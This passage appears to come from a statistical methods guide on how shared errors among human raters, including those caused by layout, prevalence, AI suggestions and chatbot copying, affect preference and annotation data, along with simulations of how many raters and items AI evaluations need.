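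Wilson and Hoskens's rater bundle model (2001) drops that assumption. It treats all the marks on one essay as a bundle and adds parameters for how much more often raters give matching marks than independence would predict. These parameters work much like the interactions in an Ising model. They reduce the weight of repeated marks, but they can't be used to tell whether raters gave matching marks because they were right.

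### Models that fit equally well and disagree about accuracy

Trying several of these models and keeping the one that fits best can fail when there are only a few tests. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that models with different forms of dependence can then fit the data about equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

For example, suppose that five raters judge each item and that each of the two responses is the correct choice half the time. The raters are unanimous on 39.3% of items, split four to one on 32.1% and split three to two on 28.6%. Two models fit these figures exactly. In the first, difficulty varies smoothly, and the raters' accuracy follows a beta distribution across items, with a mean of 75% and an error correlation of 0.2. In the second, 21% of the items are so obvious that every rater gets them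 right, and on the rest each rater is independently right 74% of the time.

| | Smoothly varying difficulty | Some obvious items |
|---|---|---|
| One rater right | 75% | 80% |
| Majority of five right | 82% | 91% |
| Majority of a very large pool right | 87.5% | 100% |

The models differ most in their predictions of what a developer would gain by hiring more raters, because only the first includes items (one in eight) that most raters get wrong.

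With enough raters per item, we could tell the two models apart. With seven raters, the first model predicts four-to-three splits on 20.8% of items and the second on 19.0%, so detecting the difference would take thousands of items. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, reports that such models are typically very hard to distinguish with ten tests or fewer.

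The example with the vendor's guide has a similar ambiguity. The improved model worked because the analyst knew that the freelancers had no common source. If they might also share a verdict, the votes show only that the two groups' verdicts match on 70% of items. The freelancers' verdict could always be correct and the guide's correct 70% of the time, or the reverse. Both possibilities predict the same votes.

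A related limit applies to estimating a population's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that choices between two responses can't identify the mix of hidden rater types, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed.

### Information that settles the question

A few trusted answers can be enough to choose between two explanations. In the example, the freelancers' majority differs from the vendor's on 34% of items, and the analyst could check 20 of these. The freelancers' majority should be right on about 16 of the 20 if the freelancers have no common source, but on almost none if the guide is always correct.

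To estimate error rates, the analyst should choose the trusted items at random instead. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that having trusted results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* proves that, with the same kind of sample, two labels per item are enough for the model with a single correlation, even if the judges are wrong more often than right.

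A vendor's records of who used which guide can also help, because they show which group each rater belongs to. A third group whose mistakes were independent of the other two groups' mistakes would resolve the ambiguity in the example, because the analyst could then treat the three groups' verdicts like labels from three independent raters. This approach fails if all three groups share a habit.

An analyst who suspects a particular cause can measure it. To check for a bias towards length, the analyst can add the difference in length between the two responses to the model, with a separate coefficient for each rater. If the vendor's raters have large coefficients and the freelancers don't, the verdict that the vendor's raters share probably reflects length. The analyst must still decide whether this is an error. If longer responses are more accurate, removing the effect of length also removes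 information about which response is correct.

### Applications to preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted a Dawid–Skene model to human labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each item's correct label could be a preference for the first response, a preference for the second, or a tie. In MultiPref, the average rater had an estimated reliability of 0.65, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

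The model classed 29% of MultiPref items as ties, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and trained language models on the rest, giving more weight to items on which reliable raters agreed. With one common training method, this raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, from 43.7% to 46.6%.

These results don't show whether the raters were independent, because the main experiments don't test for residual agreement and the model assumes there is none. If all four raters on an item make the same mistake, the item gets the greatest weight in training. HelpSteer2 has no rater codes, so Huang and colleagues used each score's position in the list instead, although the same position may belong to different people on different items.

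*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a simpler latent model for preference labels, in which a rater either pays full attention or chooses at random. This model can represent carelessness but not shared errors, because random choices don't make raters agree.

Zhao and colleagues modeled shared errors on five preference datasets, but their raters were 11 to 20 small AI models, and they used the datasets' own labels as trusted answers. The Dawid–Skene model did worse than a majority vote on three of the five. On a dataset of judgments about which response is better, Dawid–Skene was right on 55% of items, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

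The version of the method that takes the strongest factor as quality did best on votes from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 58% and majority vote scored 52%. On preferences from Reddit it scored only 54%, compared with 63% for majority vote, possibly because the strongest factor there was not quality. Another version sorts the judges into roughly independent groups and then uses patterns across three groups at a time. It scored 70% on the Reddit data and 81% on summaries, where majority vote scored 60%. Without trusted answers, a developer would not have known which version to use.

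## Labelling the same items again with other raters or under other conditions

A developer without trusted answers can collect new labels on the same items after changing one condition the first raters shared, such as their city, screen layout or the suggestions they saw. If that condition had no influence, labels from different rounds should match as often as labels from the same round. If they match less often, the shared condition caused some of the agreement within each round.

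Both rounds have to use the same items because agreement depends heavily on the items. Ambiguous prompts and rare labels then lower agreement in both rounds, so they can't explain a difference between the rounds. Where possible, the developer should also assign raters to the old and new conditions at random. Otherwise the two groups may differ in more ways than the one under study.

Changing the conditions can shift the average, for example if a new layout makes everyone flag more responses as harmful. It can also change which items raters flag without changing the average. The first effect biases an overall rate, and the second means that raters shared errors on particular items, so the developer needs to look for both.

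### Measuring agreement between rounds

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa to pairs of raters from different rounds. Suppose that rounds X and Y cover the same n items, with R labels per item in X and S in Y. Cross-replication reliability is

κ_x = 1 − d_o / d_e

d_o = (1/nRS) × Σ_i Σ_r Σ_s D(x_ri, y_si)

d_e = (1/n²RS) × Σ_i Σ_j Σ_r Σ_s D(x_ri, y_sj)

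x_ri is rater r's label on item i in round X, and y_si is rater s's label on item i in round Y. For yes-or-no labels, D is 0 when two labels match and 1 when they differ. For scores, D is the squared difference. The observed disagreement d_o compares labels from the two rounds on the same item, while the expected disagreement d_e compares labels on all pairs of items.

Suppose raters in each of two cities mark 20% of videos as sad. If we pair a label from one city with a label from the other on a random video, the two differ 32% of the time. If labels from the two cities on the same video differ 17% of the time, κ_x is 1 − 0.17/0.32, or 0.47.

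A low κ_x can mean that the two groups see the items differently, or just that individual raters are inconsistent. To separate these explanations, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within each round:

normalized κ_x = κ_x / √(agreement within X × agreement within Y)

The formula adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The result approximates the correlation that the two groups' average labels would have if each group had unlimited raters per item. A value of 1 means the groups differ no more than expected from the noise within each group. The ratio becomes unstable when internal agreement is close to zero, and can then exceed 1.

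### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues applied these measures to about 4 million judgments of facial expressions from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Raters watched videos and marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or marked that they were unsure. Each viewing produced 31 yes-or-no labels, so the 4 million judgments come from 127,078 viewings of 38,499 videos. All three cities used the same platform and form, and no video had more than two raters per city.

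| Label and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between them (κ_x) | Normalized κ_x | Ten raters from one city are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 5.7 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 7.3 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 5.5 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 1.7 |

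For sadness, raters in Mexico City agreed with raters in Budapest almost as well as with each other. For contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed well within each city but not at all between them. The measured agreement between those two cities was slightly negative, which Wong and colleagues attribute to estimation error.

Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement of the three cities on all 31 labels, so a developer who judged the pools by agreement alone would always have chosen it. But its raters often agreed with each other on judgments that raters in the other cities did not share. For the label "contemplation", internal agreement was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur and 0.05 in Mexico City, and agreement between the two cities (κ_x) was 0.04. The median normalized κ_x across all labels was 0.86 for Mexico City and Budapest, 0.74 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 0.48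 for Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

Wong and colleagues suggest that developers have trusted raters relabel a random sample of a dataset, with at least two raters per item. If the crowd raters agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, the cause may be collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the task.

### Converting the gap into a number of raters

The last column of the table assumes that the target is how people in general would label a video, beyond any one city. A label then has four parts:

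label = overall average + (what every pool sees in the item) + (what only this pool sees) + (the rater's own noise)

Raters from different pools have only the second part in common, so κ_x estimates its share of the variance. Raters from the same pool also have the third part in common, so agreement within a city estimates the two shares combined. Let c be the agreement between the cities and w the average of the agreement within each. The pool-specific part then has a share of w − c and the noise has a share of 1 − w. Both count as error for this target, and the error correlation between two raters from one pool is

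ρ = (w − c) / (1 − c)

For sadness, w is 0.516 and c is 0.471, so ρ is 0.085. By Kish's formula, ten raters from one city are then equivalent to 5.7 independent ones. For contentment in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, w is 0.543 and c is effectively zero, so ρ is 0.543 and ten raters from one city are equivalent to 1.7. However many people a developer hires in one city, the equivalent number can't exceed 12 for sadness or 1.8 for contentment. Hiring five people in each of the two cities instead of ten in one would raise it from 5.7 to 7.5 for sadness and from 1.7 to 3.2 for contentment.

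The labels for awe show why a developer should look at more than the effective number. Ten raters have an effective number of 7.3 because most of their disagreement is individual noise, which averages out. But there is so much noise that the average of ten labels is still a poor guide to what people in general would see. And when c is zero, as it is for contentment, the cities have no common view of the items, so no number of raters can measure one.

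This conversion depends on several assumptions:

- Kappa equals a share of variance only if both cities use the label about equally often.
- The two cities stand in for a wide range of possible pools. Two are very few, and the choice matters a lot. Ten raters judging contentment are worth 1.7 if the comparison is between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, but 5.5 if it is between Mexico City and Budapest.
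- Every pair of raters within a pool has the same error correlation. The data can't test this, because each video has at most two raters per city and the rater codes don't identify individuals across videos.
- The pool-specific errors of different cities are unrelated to each other.

In this model, ten raters from Mexico City would count as ten independent raters if the goal were only to measure how people in that city use the word "contentment".

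One could do a similar calculation with MultiPref's existing labels by comparing agreement within each group of raters, graduates and crowdworkers, with agreement between the two groups. A gap would show that education, or something else that differs between them, affects which responses raters prefer.

### When the thing to find is rare

Raters who work through the same stream of items also form a shared impression of how common each answer is. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, such as a weapon in airport baggage. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this prevalence effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a task in which raters identified blasts, which are cancerous cells, in images of white blood cells.

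They first reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which 57 students classified images in blocks. In the first two blocks, half the images were blasts. One group of students then saw blocks with 10% blasts and the other saw blocks with 90%, and the experimenters announced the percentage before each block. Every block drew its images from the same set of 300.

When 10% of images were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Epping and colleagues then simulated crowds by taking the majority of one, three, five or seven judgments on each image. Larger crowds missed more blasts. They also raised more false alarms when 90% of images were blasts. In almost all other conditions, both kinds of error fell as crowd size increased.

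If every blast had the same 51.1% chance of being missed, a majority vote of seven independent students would miss 52.4% of them. In practice, the effect of voting also depends on how difficulty varies between images, as in the earlier comparison of the even and trapped pools.

When blasts are rare, answering "no" more often avoids false alarms on the many other cells, so it isn't necessarily careless. But it is a serious problem if the labels are meant to train a system that finds blasts.

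A field experiment then tested some remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Epping and colleagues randomly assigned users to four groups, and 290 took part. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images were blasts. A third of the images users saw had known answers and came with feedback. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images in two groups and 50% in the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other estimated the probability of a blast.

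With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts and mistook about 10–15% of other cells for blasts. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, which brought the two rates much closer together. The unlabelled images were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the feedback.

When the miss rate is higher than the false alarm rate, users' errors are correlated because they all err more often on blasts. With a miss rate of 37.5%, a false alarm rate of 12.5% and 20% blasts, the correlation is about 0.07 even if users err independently on each image. Nine users are then equivalent to about 5.8 independent users. That figure would be lower still if some blasts were harder to identify than others.

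Epping and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities after the fact. They used the images with known answers to fit the two constants α and β in

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the original probability and f the corrected one. In the groups with 20% blasts in the feedback, correcting each user separately made matters worse. The crowd then missed around 55% of blasts, however many users it included. A second correction, applied to the crowd's average, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. By comparison, crowds of nine who answered yes or no had missed 28%.

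The second correction worked because the crowd's average was too low both on images with known answers and on the other images. A bias that raters share can therefore be easy to correct once a developer has some trusted answers, even though adding more raters would not remove it. Preference raters who look for rare harmful responses might develop a similar bias, especially if nearly all their check items are harmless.

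### Screen layout and question order

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, changed only the layout of a labelling task. They randomly assigned each of 917 American raters to one of five layouts. The raters marked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters for each tweet.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
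|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single-screen layout produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. When raters went through all the tweets twice, they marked fewer tweets as offensive if the question about offensive language came second, perhaps because they were tired.

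Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Each rater labelled about 49 tweets. If the ICC by rater were 0.05, a value assumed here for illustration, the design effect would be 3.4 and the margin of error for a difference between two layouts would be about 2.5 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report that the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two-screen layouts is significant, but it is well below that margin. The largest gaps, 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech, far exceed it.

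In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when they were asked about it second.

Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63–0.66 between the single screen and the other four layouts, and 0.70–0.74 among those four. Every majority came from three raters, so individual noise doesn't easily explain the single screen's lower agreement. The single screen must have changed which tweets raters marked as well as how many.

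For hate speech, alpha between layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Two groups of three raters using the same layout would also disagree on many tweets, but the comparison has no such repeat as a baseline, so these seemingly low values don't show how much disagreement the layouts caused. An analyst could use the three separate labels per tweet to calculate κ_x and its normalized form, which take disagreement among raters using the same layout into account.

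The order of items can also cause shared errors. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes how a rater's judgment of an item can move towards or away from the previous one. If all raters see the items in the same order, they are likely to err in the same direction on the same items. The paper recommends giving each rater a random order, which turns much of this shared error into individual noise that averages out. Randomly switching which response appears on the left does the same for errors caused by raters preferring one side of the screen.

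What raters think about beforehand may also affect their labels. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an elicitation step meant to draw on raters' lived experience. The mean harm rating was 3.12 among the 60 people who went through the step and 2.78 among the 44 who did not. Ratings of the same item were also more spread out after the step, with an average entropy of 2.05 bits compared with 1.88 without it. Part of that difference may come from having about 20 ratings per item instead of 15, because smaller samples tend to understate entropy.

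The difference in harm ratings had a p-value of 0.029 in a test on the 104 participants and below 0.0001 in a test that counted all 1,040 ratings separately.

### Showing raters an AI suggestion

Developers sometimes have an AI model propose labels for people to check, so everyone who checks an item sees the same proposal. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with 410 raters. In the main experiment, raters identified themes in 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each quote without help, and separate groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

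Of the labels GPT-4 proposed, 40% were chosen by a majority of raters when they saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions. The share chosen by all five raters rose from 8% to 28–38%. A majority of unassisted raters applied the theme of basing decisions on data to four quotes, while raters who saw suggestions as text applied it to 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions raise agreement between raters in the same way. Raters with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, and they did about as well as unassisted raters on questions that tested basic understanding.

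These results show that the suggestions strongly influenced raters, but not that they made the labels worse. Identifying themes is partly subjective, and the suggestions may have helped raters notice themes they would otherwise have missed. Schroeder and colleagues also gave some raters suggestions from Meta's Llama, which could help to distinguish this effect from copying, because Llama and GPT-4 often proposed different labels. The two assisted groups should differ about as much as the models do if raters mainly copied, but should agree more than the models do if the suggestions mainly reminded raters of themes that were really there.

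Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. Raters caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules.

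With a detection rate of 31%, a majority of five raters would catch such an error only about 18% of the time, even if they worked separately. In another case the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of raters accepted it, because recognizing that it was correct required specialist knowledge. Raters can therefore also share the error of rejecting a correct suggestion.

The experiment can't show how much harm the suggestions did, because every rater saw them. A group that extracted the figures without help might have made the same mistakes about the rules. But people who were more favourable to AI missed more of the planted errors, which shows that shared attitudes matter.

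Beck and colleagues also varied the task conditions. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect had no clear effect on later answers, and neither did offering a bonus for accuracy. When raters had to supply the right figure for each error they reported, they reported fewer errors. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, which made their accuracy slightly higher (68%, compared with 66%), but this difference in accuracy disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

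A developer who uses suggestions could withhold them from randomly chosen raters on a sample of items. The developer could then compare the agreement within each group with κ_x, the agreement between the assisted and unassisted groups. This would show how much of the assisted raters' agreement came from the suggestions.

### Raters who consult AI on their own

Raters may also use AI without being asked to, which gives them a common source that the developer doesn't know about. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this reason. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used AI to complete evaluation tasks, although internal rules prohibited tools such as ChatGPT and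 Grammarly. These reports show that this happens in professional feedback work, but not how common it is.

Most estimates of crowdworkers' AI use concern writing tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite one estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use AI to produce text, and another study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from AI. Fourteen of those 44 had noticed close similarity between different workers' answers, as one would expect if the workers shared a source.

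Estimates of fully automated participation vary much more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 survey respondents, detected automated responses from 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of these responses resembled older scripted bots more than modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and outside researchers can't check its detection tool. In the tool's own trial, it identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

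By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both found large differences between platforms.

People who consult a capable chatbot threaten independence more than random bots do, because their answers look careful and contain the same mistakes. Random bots mostly add noise. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes this partial use of a chatbot from handing over the whole task, and warns that partial use can produce data that look human but contain a model's systematic distortions.

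A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each label has a probability a of being copied from the same chatbot, and that the chatbot and the raters are equally accurate but make their mistakes independently. Two labels are both copies with probability a², which is also their error correlation. If a third of labels are copies, the error correlation is 0.11. Ten raters are then as informative as five independent raters, and no number of raters can be more informative than nine independent ones.

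The majority label can also be wrong if enough raters copy the chatbot. If raters working on their own are right 80% of the time on every item, the majority in a very large pool is still right when a third of labels are copies, because 53% of labels are right even on items the chatbot gets wrong. But if 40% of labels are copies, only 48% are right on those items, so the majority repeats all of the chatbot's mistakes. A more accurate chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but the majority can still repeat them.

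The evidence on writing may not apply to preference labels, because choosing between two responses takes less effort than composing an answer. Preference labels also have no writing style to examine. A developer could test for AI use by having some raters label the same items in a supervised room without access to AI, and by collecting labels for those items from popular chatbots. If the remote raters agree with the chatbots more than the supervised raters do, particularly on items the chatbots get wrong, some remote raters are probably copying from chatbots.

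### Errors that every group shares

Relabelling reveals only errors that change when the pool or condition changes. In world B of the earlier example, raters follow length whether or not it points to the correct response. Suppose a developer recruits a second pool in another country and its raters have the same habit. Agreement is 0.46 both within each pool and between them, so the normalized κ_x is exactly 1. The conversion would count ten raters from either pool as ten independent raters, although they are worth only 2.1 independent raters when measured against the correct answers.

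Sampling error aside, the estimate of shared error is therefore a minimum. It can rise as a developer tries rater pools and conditions that differ in new ways, so a result of zero shows only that the changes tried made no difference. Ten vendors that recruit similar people and use the same guidelines provide a weaker test than two that differ in both.

Wong and colleagues designed their measure for tasks without a single correct answer, so it can show that two groups agree but not that they are right. Some influences may also be impossible to vary. If people everywhere tend to believe confident, fluent writing, a developer won't find a pool of raters without that tendency.

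## Simulations of how many raters and items are needed

Developers must choose how many raters and items to use before collecting labels, and many rely on a formula that assumes the raters' errors are independent. *SHOE* (2026), a paper on scoring AI descriptions of images, had five raters score each item from 0 to 4. Scores for the same item had a standard deviation of 0.761, so the paper gives the average of five scores a standard error of 0.761/√5, or 0.34. This calculation misses any error that all the raters share, because a shared error doesn't make their scores differ. If the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.51. A simulation can include such dependence, and it also works for performance measures that have no simple formula.

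### How the simulations work

The usual aim is to estimate statistical power, the probability that a study of a given size will detect a real difference. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two AI models that do the raters' job, such as scoring how toxic a comment is. The better model is the one whose scores are closer to the raters'. The simulation has four steps:

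1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset. For a set of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, the researchers fitted one distribution to the comments' average ratings and another to the spread of ratings within a comment.
2. Generate N new items by drawing an average and a spread for each, then draw K human ratings per item.
3. Draw K answers per item for model A from the same distributions, and for model B from distributions altered by an amount ε. Model A is then better by construction.
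4. Test whether model A is closer to the raters than model B. Repeat the process many times and record how often the test detects the difference.

Researchers can use this method to test dataset sizes that would be too expensive to collect. In Homan and colleagues' simulations, giving each item as many as 100 raters could work better than spreading the same number of ratings over more items. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the raters' average) required at least 25 raters per item. The total of 25,000 ratings is more than most test sets have.

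A developer can also simulate a planned study. In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), 87% of 300 simulated studies recovered the true ranking of the systems with a sample size of 60, and 92% did with a sample size of 80, so the researchers took 80 as their minimum.

Homan and colleagues' method uses the simulated raters' opinion as the standard. The simulation can therefore show how many raters are needed to measure closeness to a pool's opinion, but not whether that opinion is right.

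### Dividing a fixed budget

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, held the total number of labels (N × K) fixed and compared ways of dividing it between items and raters. Their simulator handles categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". For each item it draws a set of label probabilities β, which the raters and model A both follow. Model B follows

γ = (1 − ε)β + ε × (random probabilities)

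They fitted the simulator to five datasets and tried totals from 100 to 50,000 labels, with up to 500 raters per item. The best way to divide the labels between more items and more raters per item depended on the performance metric. Accuracy compares a model's most common label for an item with the raters' most common label. Total variation compares the full distributions, so a model scores better if it matches a 60–40 split among raters. The table gives the smallest total number of labels that produced a significant difference at ε = 0.3, and the best number of raters per item at that total.

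| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

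Pandita and colleagues conclude that more than ten raters per item is often best. This holds for measures that use the full distribution of labels, but accuracy worked best with one or two raters per item in four of the five datasets.

In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, model A had higher accuracy than the noisier model B 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters on each of 25 items. With many answers per item, model B's most common answer is usually the same as model A's, so accuracy doesn't reflect the extra noise. Ties and lucky results are also more common with fewer items. Total variation still reflects the noise, and by that measure model A did better in 86% of the simulations with one rater per item and 82% of those with 100.

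The best designs for total variation use only one to eight items. This works in the simulator because model B is about equally noisy on every item. A real model may be good on some topics and poor on others, so a developer would need many more items to learn how well it performs overall.

Pandita and colleagues also needed far fewer labels than Homan and colleagues, probably because they assumed a larger difference between the models. They haven't checked their predictions against new labels because, they say, their lab couldn't afford to collect them.

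These results apply to AI models that label items themselves. The answer is simpler when raters choose between two models' responses and the developer wants an average win rate. By the earlier formula for crossed data, a fixed number of labels gives the most precise average with one rater per prompt, because every label then covers a new prompt. Extra raters per prompt are worth paying for if prompts are expensive, or if the developer wants to know how divided users are or whether raters share errors.

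### Following each rater across items

Both simulators treat ratings of different items as unrelated, as if a new person gave every rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real raters. It used a part of DICES in which 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations. One method drew items and then drew raters again for each item, so a rater's habits didn't carry over. The other drew items and raters separately and kept each chosen rater's labels on all the chosen items, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap. In the toxicity dataset, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20, so there the second method drew whole batches first. To simulate a worse model, the researchers changed a share ε of the responses at random.

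| Dataset and measure (ε = 0.3) | Raters drawn afresh: labels | Raters per item | Raters followed: labels | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |

On the toxicity dataset, simulations that tracked individual raters needed two to five times as many labels as those that drew raters afresh. On DICES, with the smaller difference of ε = 0.2, no total up to 50,000 labels produced a significant difference in accuracy when the simulations tracked raters, although 25,000 seemed enough when they drew raters afresh.

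On DICES, the best number of raters per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 because "raters per item" means something different under each method. If every item gets new raters, 25 items with 40 raters each involve 1,000 different people. If the same raters judge every item, 40 raters per item means 40 people in total, and including more people requires more raters per item.

The numbers are rough because the researchers tried every number of raters up to 10 but then only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The best number for DICES could be above 100. At ε = 0.2, the increases were smaller, from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on the toxicity data. The DICES result with 100 raters is also based on only ten conversations.

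Both studies by Pandita and colleagues report p-values instead of detection rates. Their p-value is how often a score simulated without a real difference exceeds a score simulated with one. If both sets of scores followed normal curves with equal spread, a p-value of 0.05 would correspond to a power of about 75% in a one-sided test.

### Why repeated raters reduce power

Suppose users prefer model A's responses 55% of the time. A developer has 20 raters each judge the same 100 prompts, which gives 2,000 labels. Assume an ICC of 0.05 by item and 0.03 by rater.

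| Dependence included | Design effect | Standard error (percentage points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 | 99% |
| Shared prompts | 1.95 | 1.6 | 90% |
| Shared prompts and repeated raters | 4.92 | 2.5 | 53% |

A developer who ignored the repeated raters when planning the study would expect to detect the difference almost every time, but a correct test would detect it only about half the time. If the two models were equally good, a test that treated all labels as independent would find a significant difference 38% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and a test that allowed only for shared prompts would do so 22% of the time.

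The story comparison from an earlier section has the same gap. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* calculates that 140 judgments could detect a lead of about 13 percentage points over an even split with 80% power. That calculation accounts for the story pairs but not for the seven readers. With the earlier design effect of 2.7, which accounts for both, the detectable lead is about 19 points.

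### How many votes a close comparison needs

Lee starts from the standard formula for independent votes. If raters choose the better model with probability 0.5 + δ, then detecting the difference with 90% power at the 5% significance level takes about

n₀ = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A win rate of 56% therefore requires 731 votes, and a win rate of 53% requires four times as many. Win rates this close are fairly common. Lee found that 6 of 34 well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena had win rates between 40% and 60%, as did 41% of the pairs on a similar site for computer code. Choosing which prompts to use often doesn't help. Lee proves that concentrating votes on particular types of prompt can't substantially improve detection unless some type separates the models much better than the others.

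Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes, but this is too few for a close contest. If model A wins 56% of 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. Depending on where the true win rate falls in that range, the full study could need only 66 votes or many thousands. It would be safer to decide in advance on the smallest lead that matters and plan for enough votes to detect it.

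By Lee's formula from earlier, correlation between votes raises the requirement to

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

With n₀ = 731, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the number of votes needed to 789, and a correlation of 0.001 raises it to about 2,715. At a correlation of 1/731, or about 0.0014, no number of votes is enough, because the effective sample size is always below 1/ρ.

This formula treats all the votes as one cluster, in which every pair of votes has the same correlation. That could describe a single vendor's pool with a shared taste for one model's style, but it is too pessimistic if votes are correlated only when they come from the same person. If each voter casts 20 votes and the ICC by rater is 0.05, the number of votes needed rises from 731 to 1,425, and recruiting more voters always helps.

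Lee's check of Chatbot Arena, described earlier, found that repeated prompts, which are rare there, had almost no effect. It did not address repeated voters. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), which describes a similar site for AI agents that operate computers, groups votes by judge instead.

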